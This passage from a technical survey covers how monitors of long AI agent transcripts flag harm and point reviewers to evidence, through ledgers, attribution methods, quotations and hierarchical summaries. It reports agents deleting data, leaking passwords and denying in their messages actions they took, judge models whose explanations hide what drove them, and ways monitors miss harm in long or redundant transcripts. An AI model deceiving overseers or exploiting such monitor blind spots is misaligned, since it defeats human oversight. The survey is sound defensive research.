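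In both studies, the monitors became worse at telling harmful runs from harmless ones, though one set missed too much and the other suspected too much. This difference may come from the prompts, since Yang and colleagues asked for a graded suspicion score and Martin and Roger asked for a yes-or-no verdict.

### Carrying evidence between pieces

Monitors fail on short pieces and whole transcripts for different reasons. A short piece can leave out the fact that makes an action harmful. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* found that monitors were much less accurate at judging a series of harmless-looking subtasks than at judging the harmful instruction behind them. Adding unrelated harmless subtasks lowered their accuracy further. Several designs therefore read the transcript in pieces, or read all of it once, and pass on a condensed version of the relevant parts.

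One approach is to give the monitor a running memory, a short set of notes that it updates after reading each step. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with MAGE, a monitor with a fixed-size memory, and argues that such a memory can lose weak early clues because the monitor updates it before the rest of the run happens. In the invented run, the rule at step 40 about the production database is one of many project rules, and nothing yet marks it as important. If later notes push it out, the monitor reaches the deletion without knowing that the deletion breaks a rule. The reviewer also loses the location unless each note records its step number.

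Yang and colleagues propose a ledger, a list of relevant facts that one model extracts from the whole transcript without judging them. A second model sees only this list and gives the suspicion score. For most of the violations they tested, the score difference between malicious and harmless runs recovered to more than 1.5 points in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. The ledger also reduced refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess most of the runs in which an agent split a prohibited payment into smaller ones, apparently because it thought it was being asked to help with money laundering, but it didn't refuse the neutral task of extracting entries from a log.

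The first model still has to read the whole transcript, so the ledger only shifts the problem of length from the second model to the first. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of their four types of violation. This helps the first model choose the right facts, but a company doesn't know in advance which violation a transcript contains. A neutral list can also lose what made the events suspicious. In some of the split-payment cases, the second model received what looked like a few ordinary transfers and gave a low score.

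*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* describes a method in which one model selects relevant excerpts from the transcript and another evaluates them. The study found that monitors often did better with less information, which is a reason to expect the selection to help. Excerpts also let a reviewer read the exact words behind the verdict. However, neither the second model nor the reviewer sees anything the first model leaves out.

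Hong and colleagues' method, TRACE, keeps the whole transcript. A language model called the compressor reads it and condenses it into 16 lists of numbers. A second model, the reader, takes these lists and the full transcript and produces one probability that the run is unsafe. Because the compressor sees the entire run, it can connect an early clue to a later action, which a memory built step by step may not be able to do. As the test texts got longer, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%.

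TRACE is less suited than the other designs to pointing reviewers to specific passages. A person can read a ledger or an excerpt, but not TRACE's 16 lists of numbers, and the final probability applies to the whole run. Hong and colleagues trained the system only with labels for whole runs, so it wasn't trained to identify individual steps. They do show that the attention weights in TRACE's reader, which control how much each token draws on the others, shift towards risky passages. This may hint at which passages mattered, but a passage can receive attention without having much effect on the verdict. To find out which text produced the score, someone would have to remove passages and score the run again, or calculate how sensitive the score is to each token.

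## Tracing a whole-transcript score back to its source

A monitor that reads a 400-step transcript in one go and returns a score of 0.90 doesn't score each passage separately, so a reviewer can't simply look at the highest-scoring one. Attribution methods look for the trigger span afterwards by estimating how much each passage contributed to the score. Some rerun the monitor on altered copies of the transcript, which works even with a closed model. Others need access to the model's internals because they use quantities such as gradients and attention weights.

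These methods all need a number to explain. A probe outputs one directly. A prompted monitor may write a score such as 90, but that score is coarse and may stay the same when the model becomes slightly less sure. Developers can instead use the model's internal scores for each possible next word, if they have access to them. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) forced models to label a text either "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and explained the difference between the internal scores of the two labels. It also set the credit for its own instructions to zero, so that only the text being examined could receive any. The same approach would suit a monitor that answers "suspicious" or "harmless".

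### Deleting one passage at a time

The most direct method is ablation, which means deleting a passage and running the monitor again. If T is the transcript:

credit of passage i = score(T) − score(T without i)

Suppose the invented run scores 0.90, but only 0.35 without the deletion of customer records at step 305. That step's credit is the difference, 0.55. Credit can also be negative. If the database team had approved the change in a message at step 250, removing that message would probably raise the score, and the reviewer could see that the message counts in the agent's favour.

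Ablation needs one monitor run per passage. For a 500,000-token transcript with 400 steps, the monitor would have to process about 200 million tokens to explain one alert. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this computation by testing large blocks first, then testing smaller parts only within the blocks that most affect the score. If the transcript were split into 20 blocks of 20 steps, testing every block and then every step in the most influential block would take 40 runs instead of 400. *AttriBoT* can also use a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins match the original model's results less closely.

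Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, present an algorithm whose number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the text. It measures how the output changes when many tokens are faded slightly in random combinations, then estimates the effect of removing each token completely. For an error of size ε, the number of runs is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. The guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly as tokens fade. The paper tests the algorithm on a model with one billion parameters and a small retrieval task, a much smaller setting than a monitor reading half a million tokens. Because the algorithm estimates the effects of single deletions, it also has the same main weakness as measuring them directly.

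### When either of two passages is enough

Suppose a monitor gives these scores to the version of the invented run in which the agent both deletes the customer records and posts the password on a forum:

| What stays in the transcript | Score |
|---|---|
| Both actions | 0.90 |
| Only the deletion of records | 0.90 |
| Only the forum post | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either action alone leaves the score at 0.90, so ablation gives each a credit of zero. Removing both lowers the score by 0.80, which shows that the pair matters. But nobody knows in advance which pair to remove, and a 400-step transcript has 79,800 pairs.

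Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a way to divide the credit. Start with none of the passages, add them one at a time, and note how much each one changes the score. Then repeat this for every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [score(earlier passages and i) − score(earlier passages)]

The deletion and the forum post can be added in two orders, with the rest of the transcript left in place. If the deletion comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90 and contributes 0.80. If it comes second, the score is already 0.90 and it contributes nothing. Its average contribution is 0.40, and so is the forum post's. The two averages add up to the 0.80 increase, and a reviewer would see both passages.

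The difficulty is that the number of combinations doubles with every passage added. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which divides credit among the documents a model has retrieved, found that computing exact values was feasible only for small numbers of documents. SHAP, a widely used approximation, tests only some of the combinations. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) used SHAP as a baseline for explaining a classifier of unsafe prompts, masking sets of tokens and adding up the results for each word. A 400-step transcript is much longer than a typical prompt and has 2^400 combinations of steps.

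Test sets can hide this problem by leaving out many of the cases where the evidence is repeated. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark of long documents whose makers had masked one part of a page at a time and filtered out ambiguous cases. They kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once, but 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. The second figure comes from only 30 questions, but the gap suggests that methods look better on such a benchmark than they would on repetitive text. Agents produce a lot of repetitive text because they reread files, retry commands and restate their plans.

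### Fitting a model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a cheaper method that also handles some redundancy. They designed it to find which sentences in a supplied text led a model to a particular answer. Adapted to a monitor's score, it works like this:

1. Make 64 copies of the transcript, and in each copy toss a coin for every passage to decide whether to keep or delete it.
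2. Run the monitor on each copy and record the score.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the passages present, and rank the passages by their weights.

The fitted model is:

logit(score) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the passage's weight, and b is a constant. The logit, log(p / (1 − p)), maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, which suits a linear model better. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. The method then needs fewer runs than there are passages, provided that only a few passages matter. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The 3,000 address lookups described earlier would break that assumption because each contributes only a little.

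Running the monitor 64 times on a 500,000-token transcript means reading 32 million tokens, or about 16 million if the monitor skips the deleted half of each copy. A company would only need to do this for transcripts that triggered alerts. If all 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example were this long, monitoring them once would take 5 billion tokens, and tracing the 100 alerts would take up to 3.2 billion more.

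Later methods choose their deletions more selectively. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to decide which combination to test next and needs up to 30% fewer runs, which would cut 64 runs to about 45 at best. *TracLLM* (2025) searches long texts by groups, narrowing them until a fixed number of passages remains. *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that TracLLM still takes hundreds of seconds for each output.

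Random deletion does find the two actions in the redundancy example, because both are missing from about a quarter of the copies. A linear fit to the four scores in the table, without the logit or the penalty, gives each action a weight of 0.40, the same as its Shapley value. But the fit is poor, since it predicts 1.10 with both actions present, 0.70 with one and 0.30 with neither. Errors this large are a sign that passages are interacting.

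The method fails when there is more redundancy. If each of ten passages were enough on its own to keep the score at 0.90, only one copy in 1,024 would be missing all ten. The 64 copies would most likely all score 0.90, which would make every weight zero, even though each of the ten passages would still have a Shapley value of 0.08.

### Transcripts with holes in them

Deleting a passage can leave a transcript that no agent would have produced. Without step 112, where the agent finds the production password, the script at step 305 uses a password that appears nowhere earlier in the transcript. The monitor might give this copy a higher suspicion score than the original, in which case step 112 would receive negative credit. Deleting a tool result leaves a tool call without a result, and random deletion leaves hundreds of such gaps in every copy.

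The copies are also about half as long as the original. Martin and Roger found that monitors miss more in long transcripts, so removing ordinary log output may raise the score just because less text surrounds the harmful action. The fitted model would then give that output a negative weight, even though it isn't evidence that the agent behaved well.

Instead of deleting a passage, developers can replace it with a placeholder, an alternative that Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) tested both deletion and replacement on chatbot conversations that had turned unsafe over several turns, removing the 15% of the user's words that its method ranked as the strongest evidence. Its classifier changed its verdict from unsafe to safe in 48.4% of conversations when the words were deleted and 50.0% when they were replaced with spaces. The choice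 made little difference there, but conversations have fewer dependencies than transcripts full of tool calls. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool call and its result as one unit, which at least avoids leaving a call without its result.

### Gradients and relevance

Gradient methods leave the transcript intact and measure how much the score would change if an input changed very slightly. One backward pass through the model computes this for every token. But when the score is close to 1, even the words that raised it can have gradients close to zero. The slope of the sigmoid function at score s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. *GrAInS* (2025) lists this saturation, along with instability, as a weakness of plain gradients.

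Integrated gradients get around saturation by starting from a neutral baseline, such as blank tokens, and moving towards the real text in small steps. The method adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the monitor's score, x is the numerical form of the real text, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. The credits add up to the real text's score minus the baseline's. In the redundancy example, if blanking both actions gives a score of 0.10 and the model treats them alike, each action receives a credit of 0.40.

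*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) used integrated gradients to find the words that make a model refuse a request. It divided each word's attribution score by the word's frequency in English so that common words wouldn't outrank informative ones.

In practice, the integral is approximated by an average over a fixed number of steps. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* used 50. For a 500,000-token transcript, that means reading 25 million tokens and making 50 backward passes, each of which keeps many intermediate results in memory. Even simpler gradient methods can need too much memory. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried one on eight agent transcripts and ran out of memory on the long ones. The integral also depends on the baseline, and the points between the baseline and the real text are numerical blends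 that don't correspond to any words.

Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids the 50 steps. It begins with the score at the output and hands it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j, and R is relevance. If a unit with relevance 5 received contributions of 6 and 4, it passes back 3 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. When contributions nearly cancel, however, inputs get large relevance scores even though their combined contribution is small. With contributions of 6 and −5, the same unit would pass back 30 and −25.

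Attention layers don't fit this simple rule, so relevance propagation needs special rules for them. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses a set of these rules called AttnLRP. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains that a modified gradient calculation can produce the credits in a single backward pass. Relevance propagation would then need far less compute than integrated gradients, but it would still need enough memory for a backward pass over the whole transcript. Tracing how the credit moved between layers takes many more passes.

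### Why attention weights mislead

Attention weights are convenient for tracing a score because the model already computes them. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. A crude method averages these weights across all the heads when the monitor gives its verdict, then highlights the passages with the highest averages.

But attention heads do different jobs, and a high attention weight doesn't show that the information changed the output. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found some heads that attended cleanly to the words containing an answer, and others in the same models that also attended to the first or last token. Averaging across heads mixes the useful ones with the rest. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a model correctly stated the length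 of a kicker's shortest field goal, but average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word in the match report.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

credit of passage i = Σ over all heads h of θₕ × Aₕ(i)

Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to passage i, and θₕ is the learned weight for that head. To learn the weights, the researchers made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples and chose the θ values that best predicted the effects. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once for each model. After that, explaining a new output takes less than half the time the model needs to read the text once. If the training texts were as long as the transcripts, a method that needs 64 runs for every alert would use as much compute as the training after about 1,000 alerts.

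AT2 matched methods that used many deletions per example, and it consistently beat gradients and average attention. Weights learned from general examples also worked well on specific tasks. The tests used fairly small models and covered news summaries, questions about documents, and models' own reasoning. Because AT2 learns from random deletions, it may miss the same things those deletions miss, such as text that appears many times.

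### When credit stops at a restatement

Many prompted monitors write their reasoning before they give a score. By the time such a monitor writes "90", it may already have written that the agent deleted production data, and the score may depend mainly on that sentence. If developers delete step 305 from the transcript but keep the reasoning, the score may hardly change. They can have the monitor write new reasoning for every altered copy, but this takes more compute and adds random variation to the scores.

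Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that methods that trace an output straight back to the prompt are incomplete because they ignore the text the model wrote in between. They build a graph of how the prompt and earlier output influenced each new piece of text, and add up the influence along every path. In their tests, this made attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%.

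Agents also restate earlier information, which can mislead attribution methods. If an agent writes at step 300 that it will now run the script with the password it found, an attribution method may point to step 300 and miss step 112, where the password came from. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this provenance collapse. In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would give a full refund. Ordinary attribution pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which didn't mention insurance. The claim was based on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record from much earlier in the conversation.

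Their remedy is to repeat the attribution, finding the earlier turns behind a statement, then the turns behind those, until they reach something the user or the system supplied. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. The method can use an open model to trace a transcript that a closed model wrote. For a monitor's alert, the first step would show what influenced the score, and the later steps where that information came from, which is often what the reviewer needs. However, the conversations averaged only 17 turns in one collection and 27 in the other.

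### Tests on safety classifiers and agents

Little published work applies any of these methods to a monitor's score for a long agent transcript. The closest studies explain either a safety classifier's output on a conversation or an agent's actions.

Subramanian and colleagues did the closest safety work. They had two people mark the essential user messages in unsafe conversations and checked whether each method picked at least one message from each person's list. Deleting one message at a time (ablation) succeeded in 70.9% of 117 conversations, compared with 34.8% for random choice. A model they trained specifically to locate evidence reached 99.1%. The annotators were judging what made the conversation unsafe, so ablation could miss the messages they marked and still correctly identify what influenced the classifier.

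A second test measured how much the selected words influenced the classifier itself. The researchers removed 15% of the user's words, following each method's ranking, and counted how often the verdict changed to safe. It changed in 36.8% of cases with the ranking from single deletions, 48.4% with the trained model's ranking, and 11.2% with random words. As the redundancy example would suggest, the passages that matter most individually may not be the set that matters most together. Removing the trained model's choices also changed 50.6% of the verdicts of Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, compared with 17.7% for random words. But the method can attribute a verdict only to the user's messages, while in an agent transcript the decisive passage may be a tool result or an action.

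In agent transcripts, the cause of an action is harder to find when it comes further back. Chen and colleagues used single deletions to find what led agents to take unsafe actions. The method ranked the right component first in 85.2% of cases when that component came immediately before the action, but in only 36.8% when it came earlier. Average transcript length in their collections ranged from about 7 to 22 components. In Qian and colleagues' eight transcripts, single deletion and ContextCite each ranked a correct sentence first about 81% of the time, but both methods searched only the parts of the transcript that an earlier stage had selected.

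Some tests use only short inputs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses attention to find the step where an agent failed, but it limits the input to 8,192 tokens and drops the oldest steps first. That limit is less than 2% of a 500,000-token transcript, so the rule at step 40 would probably be dropped before attribution began.

Until someone tests these methods on full-length transcripts, developers can use one that takes little compute to propose passages and ablation to check them. If learned attention picks ten passages, deleting each in turn and then all ten together takes 11 runs, or about 5.5 million tokens. Deleting all ten together would catch cases where either of two passages is enough to keep the score high, provided that both are among the ten. If the score is still 0.90 with all ten gone, the monitor is reacting to something else, and the reviewer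 should know that before relying on the highlights.

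## Quotations, message references and summaries written by the monitor

Deleting passages to find which ones produced a score can take dozens of monitor runs for a single alert. Developers usually do something simpler and ask the language model that raises the alert to also report where it found the problem. The model gives message numbers, quotations or a summary, and software turns these into links for the reviewer. This method works with closed models and adds only a few sentences to the monitor's output.

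### From numbered messages to links

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, worked with the developer Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. Its language-model scanners work like prompted monitors, except that users write their own questions. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains the process with a conversation of two messages, in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant refuses:

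1. The software labels the messages M1 and M2 and puts them into a prompt, with markers showing where the transcript begins and ends.
2. The prompt asks whether the assistant refused. It also asks for an explanation that gives the numbers of the messages it refers to.
3. The model writes its explanation, which mentions M2, and then gives its verdict on a last line with a fixed format that software can read.
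4. The software matches "M2" to the permanent identifier of the stored message and saves it with the verdict as a reference.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends asking for the explanation before the verdict because this order improves the model's reasoning and makes the verdict easier to check, though it helps less with models that already reason before answering. The guide also warns that scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and recommends reducing these errors by making scanners cite the relevant section, for instance by line number. This advice comes from practitioners' experience, and the guide doesn't measure how much either step helps.

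A model can cite only the messages it receives. By default, Inspect Scout's scanner leaves out system messages, which often contain an agent's starting instructions. If the rule about the production database in the invented run had been in a system message, the scanner couldn't have cited it. Developers can set the scanner to include system messages.

According to Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the model's default answer format in its Docent software has a label, "match" or "no match", and an explanation with citations that appear as clickable links. In one example, the reference T0B49 links to an agent's final attempt to decode an encrypted file with a guessed key.

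Developers can also give the model only part of a transcript, such as the three messages on either side of an error. Transluce's *Reading Steps* explains that these messages keep their original numbers, so the links still lead to the right place in the full transcript. A monitor that reads in chunks also needs to keep the original numbers. If numbering restarted at 1 in each chunk, a reference to message 5 could mean any of 20 messages in a 400-message transcript split into chunks of 20.

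Some evidence suggests that scanners of this kind help people find problems. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used Inspect Scout to look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as broken tools or answers left where the agent could find them. Their scanners found verified flaws in five widely used tests, including some that would have been difficult or impossible for reviewers to find without help. The scanners also missed some flaws, and their performance varied a lot between tests. Reviewers could see the scanners' output while they graded the 742 transcripts in the final comparison, which may have made them agree with it more often.

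### Checking that a quotation exists

A message number may still leave the reviewer with a lot to read, since one tool result can contain a whole file. A quotation is more precise, and a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the transcript.

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt to changing business rules. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's files contain a given rule. If the model answers that the rule is present, it must quote a continuous passage from the files, which the prompt asks it to keep to 300 characters. A program then searches the files for an exact match, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If it finds none, it changes the verdict to "absent".

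That rule would be too strict for a monitor. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, tested whether language models help professionals break their codes of ethics. For each violation of a prohibition, their judge model had to quote the offending part of the answer. They then searched for all 1,343 quotations:

| Result of the search | Quotations |
|---|---|
| Found word for word | 837 |
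| Present, but the judge had left out formatting symbols | 288 |
| Present in a shortened or reordered form | 133 |
| Not in the answer | 85 |

If the judge had been a monitor that dropped every alert without an exact match, it would have dropped 506 alerts, although only 85 of the quotations were missing from the answers. It makes more sense to remove formatting symbols before the search and keep any alert whose quotation still has no match, marking the quotation as unverified. The judge in this study quoted from a single answer, so its 6% rate of missing quotations may not apply to transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens.

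Agents also repeat themselves, so the same sentence may appear at ten steps. A monitor should therefore give a message number with each quotation, and the program should search that message first.

Even an exact quotation can mislead, because agents sometimes write things that aren't true. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examined agents that handle requests from bank customers. It used two language models to compare what the agents wrote with what they did. In 26.1% of the 287 runs in which an agent broke a conduct rule, both models found that the agent's message denied the action it had taken. A monitor could quote such a message word for word, and the reviewer would think the agent had correctly refused. To show what an agent did, a monitor should quote the tool call and its result, and use the agent's messages as evidence of what it told people.

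### Summaries of summaries

Quotations are less useful when the harm comes from many ordinary actions. A user who asks an agent to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which uses fake clicks to cheat advertisers. Anthropic faced this problem after October 2024, when it let customers use Claude to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the company's solution in February 2025.

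A language model first summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary reduces it to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt, and a model turns them into a report, usually on one user. The report describes the different kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

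The prompt also defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each. Anthropic uses the tier the model assigns to decide which cases people should review. The model also has instructions to flag clearly harmful use that the definitions don't mention. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample helps reviewers check whether the cited interactions are typical. But it doesn't help when the report wrongly makes a user look harmless, because the reviewer then stops before reading any interactions.

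Anthropic's staff checked the first-stage summaries against the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor faults and are early results for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better. Sumers and colleagues had no comparable figures for the second stage, which is harder to assess because it draws broader conclusions, but they said its reports were highly reliable in practice. At a 4% error rate, a report on a busy user that covers 200 interactions would draw on about eight summaries with serious inaccuracies.

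Anthropic has continued to use the method. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists it as a way to monitor both computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity, but gives no new accuracy figures. Other researchers have borrowed the idea to study how agents change during training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced each transcript from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed each batch of 36 summaries to 10,000 tokens, making the final text about 180 times shorter than the original transcripts.

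Anthropic has also continued to read a random sample alongside the flagged cases. In 2026 the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search contractors' chats that had run without its usual biology filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 62 flagged transcripts remained after the company set aside those from its own teams and from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises.

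### Whether summaries improve monitoring

The main outside test of Anthropic's method, hierarchical summarization, used CUAHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models monitor agents on 52 such tasks, including disabling a firewall and stealing passwords. Monitors that judged the agent's actions step by step and could see its reasoning caught 77% of the malicious tasks on average. Hierarchical summarization improved the results by up to 13%, and it helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet when each served as the monitor.

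This is encouraging, but the measure counts only the malicious tasks that a monitor flags. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, so the result doesn't show whether summaries would reduce false alerts. The runs were also short, limited to 15 steps by default, and the researchers didn't test whether the summaries would direct a reviewer to the right place.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a summary can help a monitor, because it included both harmful and harmless runs. A small language model turned each transcript into a ledger, as Yang and colleagues' method does, but without knowing which rules would later matter. The same model then checked the ledger against one rule at a time. The researchers measured the chance that a run that broke a rule would get a higher suspicion score than one that didn't; guessing would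 give 50%. For rules that required combining several facts, the chance was 77.7% when the small model read the ledgers, 70.6% when it reread the full transcripts, and 71.3% when a larger model reread them.

The ledgers had a target length of about 1,100 tokens, while the transcripts had a median length of 27,800. The ledgers worked less well when the evidence was in a long tool output or in the wording of a message, and when they didn't record who took each action. In those cases, a reviewer would need the original transcript.

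Summaries can also make the original harder to find. In Anthropic's system, the report cites whole interactions, so a reviewer who follows a citation may still have a very long text to read. The second model hasn't seen the original interactions and can quote only the passages that the first summary includes. Docent has a similar limit. Transluce warns that each step of an analysis can cite only the items it receives directly, not the sources an earlier step cited. Developers who want the final report to link to a particular tool call therefore have to pass its message number through every stage.

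Summaries can also repeat an agent's own version of events. *Transect* (2026), a tool that uses Inspect Scout to turn long runs into reports, labels helper agents by the instructions they received. According to its documentation, the helpers may have done something different.

### Why a correct quotation may not be the real reason

A monitor can quote a relevant passage accurately even if that passage did not lead it to raise the alert. When a language model explains its verdict, it generates new text in response to the request for a reason, and this text may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. Reviewers can search the transcript to confirm that the quoted words appear there, but this doesn't show whether those words influenced the score.

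Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) demonstrated the problem in *The Silent Judge*. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers and briefly explain the choice. They also added labels that should have made no difference, such as a note that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. On one set of 100 questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, though the answers' text hadn't changed. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations, which instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

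The required format put the choice before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't affect the choice. Inspect Scout asks for the explanation first, so that it can influence the verdict. This doesn't fully solve the problem. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that reasoned before answering also failed to mention the hints they had followed.

Anichkov and colleagues found a related problem in their ethics judge. Its prompt included two fields describing how each task threatened the professional code. When they removed these fields, the judge found violations in a net 6% fewer of 700 cases. Because the judge quoted its evidence from the answer, its quotations could not have revealed this influence.

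One remedy is to make the model commit to its evidence before it reaches a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare summaries that carried misleading labels. In their method, the model first writes notes with cited passages, then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can't edit. This made the model's choices and explanations much less sensitive to the labels.

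Some monitors already work in a similar way, with one model selecting excerpts and another judging only those excerpts. A program could check the excerpts before the second model judges them. The reviewer would then see everything from the transcript that went into the score, but still wouldn't know why the first model chose those excerpts.

### When good evidence is enough

A reviewer may reasonably not care whether the quotations show why the monitor raised an alert. The reviewer's job is to decide whether the agent did something wrong, and the evidence for that is in the transcript. Suppose a monitor raises an alert in the invented run because of an irrelevant feature, such as an unusual file name, but then quotes the rule at step 40, the password at step 112 and the deletion at step 305. Those quotations misrepresent why the monitor raised the alert, but they are what the reviewer needs,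 and a faithful pointer to the file name would be much less useful.

Some automated fact-checkers already work on this principle. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program accepts a language model's verdict that a claim is true or false only if the model has also identified at least one passage that supports the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. Otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". The program doesn't try to determine how the model reached its verdict.

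This argument is weaker when the quotations don't confirm a real problem. If the monitor reacted to the password on the public forum but quoted only an approved deletion, the reviewer would dismiss a justified alert.

The same problem can arise when a probe raises the alert and a language model then writes the explanation. The language model has no direct information about what triggered the probe, so it can only look for something suspicious. The reviewer can use any clear evidence of harm it finds, but if it finds only a weak case, the reviewer can't tell whether the probe was wrong or the language model missed the relevant passage. Instructions that allow the model to report finding no evidence would at least stop it from offering a poor quotation instead.

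The argument fails altogether when developers try to fix the monitor. Suppose 85 of its 100 alerts are false, and most of them occur because the monitor reacts to the word "production" in file names. If its explanations instead cite unusual commands, developers may rewrite the instructions about commands without fixing the cause. Reading more explanations won't necessarily help. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, someone could have read every explanation without learning that the dates mattered. The researchers discovered the dates' effect by swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts.

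To test the effect of the file names, developers could replace "production" with a neutral word throughout the 85 transcripts and count how many alerts disappear. They can run a similar test on each quoted passage by removing it and rescoring the transcript (ablation), though this can miss a passage's influence when another passage is enough to keep the score high. A later section covers more formal tests of faithfulness.

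## Testing whether a pointer is correct, faithful and complete

Developers have to test a monitor's pointers for three properties separately, because passing one test is little evidence of passing the others. A pointer is correct if it marks the text that people would mark as evidence. It is faithful if it marks the text that drove the monitor's score. A set of pointers is complete if it covers every problem in the transcript that the reviewer needs to know about.

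The standard tests come from research on text classifiers. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven collections of texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer, and proposes ways to score the passages a model selects.

### Comparing highlights with human marks

Tests of correctness compare a pointer with a span that a person has marked, using three measures:

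- Precision is the share of the highlighted words that the person also marked.
- Recall is the share of the person's marked words that the pointer highlights.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both spans divided by the number in either.

Suppose an annotator marks 40 words of a 100-word tool call that deletes customer records, and the monitor highlights the whole call. Recall is 100%, precision is 40%, and IoU is 40 / 100, or 0.40. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only when IoU is above 0.5, so this highlight would be a miss, even though the reviewer would see everything the annotator marked.

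*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold to test models that check prompts sent to chatbots. Its collection has 6,011 prompts with marked spans for harmful actions, their targets, and phrases that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. People annotated the first 1,000 prompts by hand. For later ones, a language model proposed the spans and people corrected them.

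Piano and colleagues scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Gemma2-9b, a small model trained on the collection, scored 0.84 at finding the spans. Llama3.3-70b and GPT-4o-mini, which had only a prompt with a few examples, scored 0.64 and 0.63. These two scored 0.92 and 0.90 at deciding whether a whole prompt was safe, so accurate verdicts don't guarantee accurate highlights. Part of the gap came from the harmless phrases, since both models rose to 0.79 at finding spans when they no longer had to mark those phrases.

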